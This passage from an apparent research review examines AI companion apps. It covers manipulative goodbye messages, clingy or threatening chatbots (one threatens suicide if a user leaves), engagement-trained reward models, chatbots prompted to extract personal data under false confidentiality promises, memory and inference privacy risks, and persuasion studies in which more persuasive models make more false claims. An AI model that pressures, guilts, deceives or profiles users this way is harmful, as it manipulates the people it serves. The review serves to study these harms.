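| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which people had to answer to learn what the thing was. It added about 80 seconds and three messages. News reports often repeat the paper's claim that engagement rose "up to 14 times", which refers to the number of messages. The published averages give a ratio nearer 16, but it is that large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages.

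Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty or entertained the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out reply kept people chatting. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending quick complaints. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. These explanations are less certain than the effect because people rated their feelings only after the extra chat, which could have influenced their ratings.

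The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who reassured a pleading Jessie that it had "been more than enough", but another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

The needier and more forceful replies made people want to abandon the app, while the fear-of-missing-out reply had no detectable effect of this kind. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. They rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they do notice it somewhat, but not enough to put them off. A company that tracked both time spent and cancellations would learn to use fear-of-missing-out replies instead of needy or forceful ones.

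These effects did not require attachment. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The apps use the language of close relationships, but these experiments can't show whether that language works better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Such a person might feel guilty, which people new to the companion did not.

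### Sixteen romantic relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a long romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Most had used dedicated companion apps, but five had formed the relationship with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, or both Claude and Gemini.

Several companions claimed to need the user. One woman told her companion she loved it, and it kept asking whether she was sincere. When a man mentioned he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped talking about his studies and asked what was worrying it. In the 1990s, the sociologist Sherry Turkle saw people respond similarly to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. She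 argued that people become attached to machines that ask for care, even when they know the machines understand nothing.

Companions also escalated the relationship unprompted. One ended an essay it wrote for a user by thanking "my human partner". When she questioned the phrase, it asked whether she was willing. Another made every topic sexual and continued after the user objected.

In the most alarming case, a woman wanted to leave a jealous companion on Character.AI. It had already told her not to wear a dress to a party, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She said this scared her, although she knew it was not a real person. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book she hadn't read, so the model may have made the threat because it was playing that role.

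One woman said her companion would get angry and block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The app limited her free messages each day, so an argument used them up quickly and she had to pay to make peace.

Interviews with 16 people can show that these things happen and what they feel like, but not how often they happen. The researchers recruited on social media and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, and they let participants choose which excerpts to share, both of which favour dramatic stories. The companions did not always keep people talking, since six of the 16 relationships had ended. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to draw on the same interviews, describes a man who lost interest once his exams were over and a woman who deleted her app as she recovered from a breakup. Others left because the relationship took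 up too much time.

### What companies gain

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Users who spend more time in an app see more ads and are more likely to reach the limit on free messages. When De Freitas and co-authors ran their audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and all the apps except Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish's owner is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a social aim.

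Conversations are also useful as data. Chai Research, the company behind Chai, advertises a private collection of more than 4 billion messages between users and bots. It can use such records to learn which replies keep people writing and to train its next model. The company's *Applied Research* describes better AI as the only thing that raises "metrics such as monetization and engagement".

A longer chat isn't always good for business, however. The company pays for the computing power behind each reply, so if it charges a flat monthly fee, it may prefer a user who chats briefly and renews for years. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's former chatbot Zo, found that people who had very long conversations returned for fewer conversations. The long chats may not have driven them away, since some people may have tried Zo just once, at length. But a company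 that looks only at minutes per session could mistake a user who is tiring of the app for a loyal one.

### Designed or learned

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion apps are "designed to hold onto" their users. Their interviews and chat excerpts show what the chatbots wrote, but not why. A clingy reply could come from an instruction in the system prompt, from training that rewards long conversations, or from the fiction and role-play in a model's training text, where lovers often beg each other to stay. Knox and colleagues include engagement targets and training text among their hypotheses about what causes harmful traits in companions, which they leave for others to test.

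At least one company, Chai, has openly trained its chatbot for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Chai used records of users' behaviour to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a conversation would continue after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the reward model filtered out those with low scores. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. If needy replies kept people writing, this method would favour them without anyone telling the chatbot to be needy.

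Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. Its 2023 training method may have rewarded other things, such as humour or flirtation, and its models had probably changed by the time of the audit. Training for engagement does not by itself predict how often an app will try to stop users from leaving.

Companies can also select for clinginess without training for it. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that performs better. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a long series of such tests can push a chatbot towards retaining people even if no one at the company intends it.

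Some evidence also supports the role-play explanation. The suicidal boyfriend came from a book, and one of the users with a needy companion had built it on ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a romantic partner. Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie offer huge numbers of characters, and the audit sampled popular ones. If users favour intense characters, or the app recommends them, the audit will have found more drama than the underlying model produces by default.

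Each of these causes would require different evidence. System prompts and internal messages would reveal a deliberate instruction, though outsiders would usually need a leak or a court order to see them. To test the effect of engagement training, a company could send the same thousand goodbyes to its model before and after that training and compare the replies. Outsiders could test the effect of the fictional role by having one model play several characters, such as a jealous lover and a cheerful librarian. If only the lover begs users to stay, the character is the main cause.

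Somebody normally writes or approves an app's fixed buttons and menus, so they are stronger evidence of deliberate design than a chatbot's replies. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". It also criticises ChatGPT's reminder to take a break, which lets the user keep chatting or click "this was helpful".

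The audit didn't find Flourish pressuring users to stay, which shows that a companion app can let people end a conversation. Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in both purpose and business model, so the audit can't show which difference matters. But whatever first caused a chatbot to plead with users to stay, a company that knows about the behaviour and doesn't change it is choosing to keep it.

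### Staying longer is not the same as being persuaded

These studies measured whether people kept talking, not whether their beliefs changed. Replying to "one more thing" takes a few seconds, and a person can do it out of curiosity or politeness without trusting the chatbot. Changing a vote or a medical decision means giving up a view the person may have good reasons to hold. A tactic that keeps people talking could therefore fail completely at changing their minds.

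Longer conversations give a controller more chances to bring up a product or a candidate. But the pleading and the arm-grabbing made people more inclined to quit the app, and someone irritated with a companion is probably less likely to take its advice.

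## How private data reach a chatbot and become a profile

An app that keeps people talking collects more of what they say, but chatbots also get personal information in other ways. Memory carries details from one chat to the next. Connected accounts give the chatbot access to email and files, and phones and smart glasses can add locations and images. The language model can also infer things the user never mentioned.

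### What people say when a chatbot asks

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves without being asked. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses of real chatbot conversations in which users had shared medical records, payslips and details of their relationships. Users also reveal information about friends and relatives, who have not consented to this.

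Practice seems to make confiding in an AI feel normal. In the five-day memory trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants became more accepting of people telling an AI intimate things. Their views on this shifted more than their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from a chatbot. They also didn't find the chatbots that knew about them clearly creepier than the one that didn't.

Zhan and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot's operator sets out to collect personal information. They made twelve chatbots by giving three freely available language models four different sets of instructions, then randomly assigned each of 502 adults to one chatbot. The benign version only chatted. The direct version asked for personal details. The "user-benefit" version was instructed to help with the person's request before asking. The reciprocal version was instructed to do the same, but also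 to respond with empathy, tell short stories about other people in similar situations and promise confidentiality. Participants talked about whatever they liked and learned the purpose of the study only at the end. The researchers then used software to count the personal details in each conversation.

| Version | Personal details collected | Conversations in which people showed discomfort | Confirmed cases of false details |
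|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none in most conversations | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | The most, level with user-benefit | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | The most, level with direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, clearly more than benign | None reported | 4 |

Over 90% of the people who talked to one of the three data-seeking versions disclosed something. In a comparison group, only 24% disclosed anything when a form asked for the same kind of information in exchange for a more personalised chat. Much of what the chatbots collected was not very sensitive. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health problems and income.

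People seem to have felt safest with the reciprocal version because it was friendly and empathetic and appeared to share something in return. One participant compared it to "chatting with a friend", whereas another said of the direct version, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The reciprocal version's questions also followed more closely from what people were already talking about. One participant who wanted help changing jobs was annoyed when the user-benefit version asked about name and age rather than about skills. People rated the reciprocal version's questions as no less relevant or justified than the benign version's, and they trusted the two versions about equally. A few people found the reciprocal version's stories inauthentic.

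Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective because people gave it mostly true answers and saw little risk in doing so, although it collected fewer details than the two blunter strategies. All three data-seeking versions asked for personal information about equally often, so the difference in false answers probably comes from how they asked. But the reciprocal version combined empathy, stories and promises of confidentiality, and the trial can't show which of these mattered.

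The result fits the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a friendlier manner made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. A chatbot seems to get most of the information by asking for it, and being friendly seems to keep people from lying or objecting. Each participant in the earlier study had only one conversation, with an unfamiliar chatbot, so that study can't show how much an AI companion could collect over a year.

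These chatbots were also easy to build. A system prompt was enough to get around the models' safeguards, and the two smaller models would have run on an ordinary computer. The largest model collected the most personal data. People noticed that it asked for too much, but they didn't see it as a greater risk to their privacy.

### What memory keeps

A language model doesn't normally retain a conversation after it ends, so the operator's software adds stored notes to the model's context, the text the model processes before it replies. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the software rewrote these notes at the end of each day and put them into the next day's system prompt.

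OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of ChatGPT's memory. The older one keeps a list of separate facts, which ChatGPT adds on its own or when the user asks. The newer one continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the user's plan and country, memory can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Google's Gemini has "personal context", which Akbulut and colleagues describe as a dedicated place for users to share information about themselves.

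Users can read and correct ChatGPT's memory summary, but the summary leaves some things out. Deleting information can also take several steps. Suppose a woman regrets telling ChatGPT about a gambling debt. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT should bring the debt up less, but the original chat remains. To remove the information, she has to delete both the chat and any saved memory of the debt, because deleting one can leave the other in place. She also has to delete any files that mention the debt and disconnect any accounts containing information about it.

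OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. OpenAI says it also removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already separated from the user's account or has to keep for security or legal reasons. So a chatbot that no longer mentions something may still have access to it, or its operator may still have a copy.

### What a mailbox adds

A connected account can reveal things that a user would never think to tell a chatbot. Suppose Martin asks his assistant which weekend in March he is free to help his friend Lena move house. He has already connected his email by signing in with his email provider and approving the assistant's access. Services commonly use a standard called OAuth for this step, which OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists among the protections for its business customers. OAuth gives the assistant a digital key with limited permissions, so Martin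 doesn't have to share his password.

The model turns Martin's question into a search for emails that mention dates in March. The email provider sends back the matches, and the assistant's software puts the most relevant passages into the model's context. Three of them are quite ordinary:

- A clinic writes, "Please don't eat after midnight on the 11th, and bring someone who can take you home."
- The electricity company writes, "Thank you for agreeing to pay your winter balance in four instalments. The second is due on 15 March."
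- His sister writes, "I'll be at Mum's on Saturday the 20th. You can have the Sunday, same as last time."

The assistant tells Martin that he is free on the last weekend of the month, which is what he wanted to know. He has said nothing about his health, money or family, but the emails suggest that he is about to have a medical procedure, that he couldn't pay a bill in full, and that he and his sister avoid each other. If memory is on, the software may store all three points in a summary, and they could affect a conversation in June about something else. The point about his sister could be wrong, since she may just work on Sundays.

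An assistant's settings and the user's account determine what it may keep from a mailbox. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can create new memories from connected apps when the rules for that app permit it, though some apps and sensitive sources block this. ChatGPT can also use connected information to suggest questions before the user asks anything. If Martin disconnects his email, ChatGPT can no longer search it, but chats and memories that already contain his emails remain until he deletes them.

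When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may also send that app relevant parts of the conversation and relevant memories, along with the user's IP address and approximate location. The company behind the app handles this information under its own privacy policy. A single request can therefore leave personal details with two companies, and Martin's sister, who wrote one of the emails, has no say in this.

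### Assistants that keep looking

Martin's assistant searched his email because he asked it a question. Newer products also look for useful things to do between conversations. OpenAI launched one such product, dots, in September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". A dot has its own computer, can use whatever apps the user connects, and begins with context from ChatGPT's memory.

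OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the release of dots to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, describes how a dot might catch an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill, or notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. These services are useful, but a dot can provide them only by examining bills and receipts that the user hasn't asked about.

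Albergotti (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* that Meta's competing agent, Muse, can connect to email, calendars and health information. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer within Meta's data centres that also holds the data from each connected service. Users decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send messages. Muse can act on details a user has mentioned only once, turn a recipe video they saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and remember their friends' dietary restrictions before inviting them to dinner. The user's profile therefore includes facts about their friends.

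Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations, or the data on the virtual machine, with its advertising systems. It may use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. The rules differ for other Meta products. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported in August that Meta's privacy policy allowed the company to use data people shared with it, including data from business Google accounts, to train AI and target ads. Someone who has read the promises about Muse could easily assume that they cover all Meta products.

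Chatbots can also get private data from sensors. ChatGPT shares a phone's precise location with a connected app only if the user turns that feature on. Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses, which have cameras and microphones and could record a user's home and the people in it. In its announcement, Meta doesn't say what data from the glasses Muse would keep.

### What a model can infer

Researchers have long tried to infer people's traits from their writing, but language models have made this more accurate and much easier on a large scale. Much of the recent work builds on a 2024 paper by Robin Staab and colleagues, who showed that language models could infer traits such as a writer's location, income, age and sex from ordinary text.

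*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the method formally. An attacker gives a model a text and instructions to infer certain traits of the writer, such as age, city and gender. The model guesses each trait and scores one point for each correct guess. The attacker would look for the model and instructions with the highest average score across many writers.

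Removing names from the text doesn't prevent this. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that software for hiding names of people and cities is not very effective against indirect clues. For example, a user may never name their city but mention a landmark that exists only there. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also cites research showing that models learn more about a person over repeated conversations. A user might complain about night shifts one week, a bus route the next and a new uniform after that. Together, these details could identify the hospital where the user works.

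An assistant that writes messages for its user can also leak such clues to other people. If Martin's assistant asks Lena to collect him from the clinic because he can't drive afterwards, she may well guess that he is having a procedure, even though the assistant never mentioned one. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this by showing a model only one outgoing message and giving it three guesses at a private fact about the sender. Needing a lift doesn't count as a private fact, so the model would have to guess why Martin needs one.

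Researchers can score a model's guesses about age or location because they know the right answers. Guesses that someone is lonely or has fallen out with their sister are much harder to check. When a trait is rare, many of the people a model flags won't have it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have serious debts, and a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 people it flags, or about 30%, have serious debts.

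This is a bad result for a user whom the model has wrongly labelled as a debtor. But a lender looking for desperate customers would find them six times as often among flagged users as by choosing people at random, because they make up 30% of flagged users and 5% of all users. A profile can therefore be useful to a controller even when it is wrong about most of the people it describes. Researchers have directly tested whether a profile also makes a chatbot more persuasive.

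### Who can read it

The large companies say they restrict access. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. It says a limited number of its staff and contractors may read users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user opts out, improve its models. OpenAI logs this access, and says it doesn't sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. It also advises people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review.

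An employer may also be able to read what an employee confides in ChatGPT on a work account. On some of the ChatGPT plans that OpenAI sells to large organisations and universities, authorised administrators can obtain records of conversations.

Many apps promise encryption, which scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. This protects messages from outsiders who intercept them or steal the disks that store them. But the company running the app usually has the key, and its software normally has to unscramble a message before the model can answer it. The company can therefore truthfully say that it encrypts conversations even if its staff can read all of them.

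Preventing the operator from accessing users' data takes more work, such as running the model on the user's own device or in specially protected hardware. Meta promised a version of Muse for later in 2026 that would encrypt everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Muse launched without this protection. Meta's AI app already has an Incognito Mode that, according to Axios, processes chats in an environment Meta can't access.

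Some smaller apps don't keep even basic privacy promises. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a companion app that Noé Campo built in three weeks and ran alone from Paris. The app told users, "All conversations are encrypted", and said that what happened with their companion stayed between the two of them. Neither claim was true. Campo could open every conversation and uploaded photo, and the app had tagged about a third of the photos as "intimate". He told the Bureau that it was "scary how much people trust websites", and that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible.

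Seewa AI had only about 400 users, but a second developer, Minh Luong, described much the same practice at OpenCharacter, which he said had 100,000. He said he had read many of their chats and found some of them disturbing. He has since sold the platform to a buyer he did not name. A third developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, has a more defensible reason to read chats, because he and his wife review flagged conversations to moderate their app. The Bureau spoke to only four developers, so its account can't show how common this is, but it does show that users can't tell from an app's privacy promises who is reading their chats.

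Campo also used people's chats to bring them back to the app. If someone hadn't replied for several days, an automated system sent them an email based on their last conversation. His example was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The user had made that complaint to a companion that promised secrecy.

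## How much personal data add to persuasion

Chatbots can change people's opinions without knowing anything about them, at least when the chatbots argue openly for a position, as they did in almost all the research so far. A profile therefore helps a persuader only if it makes a chatbot more persuasive than it would be without one.

### What a chatbot achieves without a profile

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A typical one moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation. Reading a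 200-word message by the same model had an effect about a third smaller. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also had a reward model pick the chatbot's replies, as Chai had done, but trained it to predict changes of opinion instead of longer conversations. This added 2.3 points to freely available models and made one that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

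Instructions mattered too. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches one might expect from a caring friend did worse than the simple instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Across all the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

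### More claims, more of them false

The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in their experiments made about 6, 16% of them inaccurate.

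The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts probably runs out of accurate ones. Someone who trains a companion purely to persuade may therefore unintentionally train it to misinform people.

Users are unlikely to notice when an AI makes false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt it had lied or made things up. In these experiments, newer models moved people about 14 points, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from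 about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI companion could return to a topic every week, but studies of single conversations can't show whether repetition would sustain the effect or just annoy people.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

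*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing took more effort than changing a number on a survey, because participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

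The researchers found no correlation between how much a chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signing, either among the 15 versions in the first experiment or among the 8 in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who already had.

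AI can also persuade people to give small amounts of money. In one of the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, compared with 7 pence more for those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

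The petition experiments compared so few versions that they could have missed a moderate correlation between opinions and actions. They still give reason for caution about research on personalisation, which mostly measures opinions. A profile that barely helps a chatbot change people's minds might still help it get them to act, for instance by showing who already agrees and only needs prompting.

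### What the 81% figure means

The best-known evidence that personal data make AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have them.

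This comparison changes both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knew. GPT-4 without personal data also did somewhat better than the human opponents, with odds 21.9% higher, though that could easily be chance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates their effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data (1.812 divided by 1.219 is about 1.49), but the margin of error runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The trial therefore can't rule out that the data made no difference. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in *Author Correction* (September 2026).

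Odds are also easy to confuse with probabilities. Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of agreeing with her opponent after debating another human. Her odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives odds of 0.78, which is a probability of about 44% (0.78 divided by 1.78). Raising the probability itself by 81.2% would give 54%.

Personal data can explain only part of the increase from 30% to 44%, because GPT-4 without the data would already bring her to about 34%. If the 48.7% estimate is right, the data add the remaining 9 points or so. The margin of error runs from a loss of less than one point to a gain of 20.

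In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) misread the figure as the amount by which personalisation increases the probability of persuasion when they calculated how many participants their trial needed.

### Small gains from tailoring

The much larger experiments of 2025 found a smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, the model received a participant's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. In the others, the researchers added nine personal details, such as age, gender and party, and used all this to train either the chatbot or the reward model that picked its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts had added five times as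 much as the average for personalisation.

Political campaigners use the term "microtargeting" for tailoring messages to individuals or small groups. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the debate study, described earlier findings on microtargeting with AI as a "fragmented picture". Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found no significant gain in persuasiveness. Almog Simchon and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite political advertisements to suit people's personalities, which made the advertisements slightly more persuasive.

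Sandra Matz and colleagues reported the most favourable results for personalised messages. In four studies with 1,788 people, they had ChatGPT match messages to people's personality or political outlook. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people found the matched messages more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more.

A study without an unpersonalised comparison group can badly overstate how much personalisation adds to persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, participants received replies that fitted their political preferences, and a later analysis made personalisation look like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included people who received no personalised replies, and the difference between the groups was not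 significant.

In a trial, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should follow expert advice and set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts. It made the same arguments to everyone, but for some people it explained them with comparisons from their work, studies or hobbies. Tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive than a neutral one that knew nothing about the person, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis. Combining the two was more persuasive than using either alone, but no more persuasive than the neutral assistant. In every version, most of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

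Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 people texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, which drew on each reader's profile, changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, so adding a profile isn't enough to make a text persuasive. A small model that also used the profiles had more effect with extra training on persuasive writing than without it. The trial didn't include unpersonalised versions of any model's texts, so it can't show whether the profiles helped.

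### Donations, advertisements and heartbeats

Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can make it less persuasive than a generic one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short social media posts appealing for cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less.

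In the second experiment, with 642 people, a matched post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a mismatched one. The gain from accurate tailoring was about a quarter of a cent per post. Tailoring had not helped in the first experiment. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts, and these were the same in both experiments, so the different result must be due to the new participants, the new human-written posts or chance. Even in the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's matched and generic posts as equally persuasive, and its mismatched posts as less persuasive.

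*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by AI with advertisements written by people in two experiments. In the first, the advertisements matched people's personality traits, and the 400 participants liked the AI's versions about as much as those by human experts, choosing them 51.1% of the time. In the second, the advertisements used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, and the 800 participants chose the AI's versions 59.1% of the time. Neither experiment compared a personalised advertisement with a generic one, so the results don't show whether tailoring works better than general techniques.

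Bodily signals differ from other personal data because they change during the conversation and people can't easily withhold them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu et al., 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received the readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew the chatbot was using their readings, they rated the adaptive version's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and in 12 of 46 without.

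This effect is large, but the ordinary chatbot had neither the readings nor the instructions to adapt, so the readings may not have caused it. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements. In a preliminary test, judges nearly always noticed emotional adaptation when the model had both readings and instructions, but only 15% of the time when it had instructions alone. The readings clearly changed what the model wrote, but it is unclear whether they gave it accurate information about the person. Researchers could test this by giving the model somebody else's heart rate.

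### Why the results disagree

The table includes only trials that compared a personalised chatbot or message with an unpersonalised one.

| Trial | Personal data | Format | Difference from the unpersonalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, in some versions also nine facts | Conversation | 0.43 points more agreement out of 100 |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Six demographic facts | Short debate | Odds 48.7% higher, but not statistically significant |
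| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies and hobbies | Conversation | Less persuasive, except in combination with warmth |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Single post | No clear gain in one experiment, a quarter of a cent in the other |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Spoken conversation | 0.57 points more movement on a seven-point scale |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how good the generic version was. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each stage of a debate. That left little room for facts, so tailoring may have had more to add. The models in the 2025 experiments could fill a nine-minute conversation with evidence. If evidence accounts for most of the persuasion, a profile can add less.

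The format should also matter, with profiles helping more in single messages than in conversations. In a conversation, people reveal what they care about when they argue back, so even a chatbot with no profile can adapt to them, while the writer of a single message has to guess. The results from Matz and Simchon fit this expectation, but the null result from Hackenburg and Margetts does not.

Researchers also measured different outcomes. People may call a message persuasive without changing their minds, as one participant in the heart-rate study said of the chatbot's arguments. In that study, the heart-rate readings were associated with a difference of 1.42 points in how persuasive people found the chatbot, but only 0.57 points in how far their opinions moved. Both scales had seven points, but the first figure covers only the conversations before participants knew about the sensing.

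*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. Only one, from the debate study, involved personalisation, so pooled results can't yet show how much personal data adds to persuasion.

Current evidence suggests that knowing a few demographic facts or questionnaire answers about a person adds little to how persuasive a chatbot can be by arguing well, but an AI companion may have far more personal data than that.

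### Email, files and months of chats

No published trial appears to have given a persuader access to somebody's real email, files or months of conversations, so the effect of such data on persuasion is unknown.

One controversial experiment did use people's real writing to persuade them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in more than 1,500 comments that University of Zurich researchers had 34 undisclosed AI accounts post on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts tailored their arguments to users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which they inferred from the users' earlier posts. This still reduced each person's history to a few demographic facts, and the analysis doesn't measure how much the tailoring added. In the five-day memory trial by Akbulut and colleagues, a chatbot had access to previous conversations, but it gave advice and did not argue for a position.

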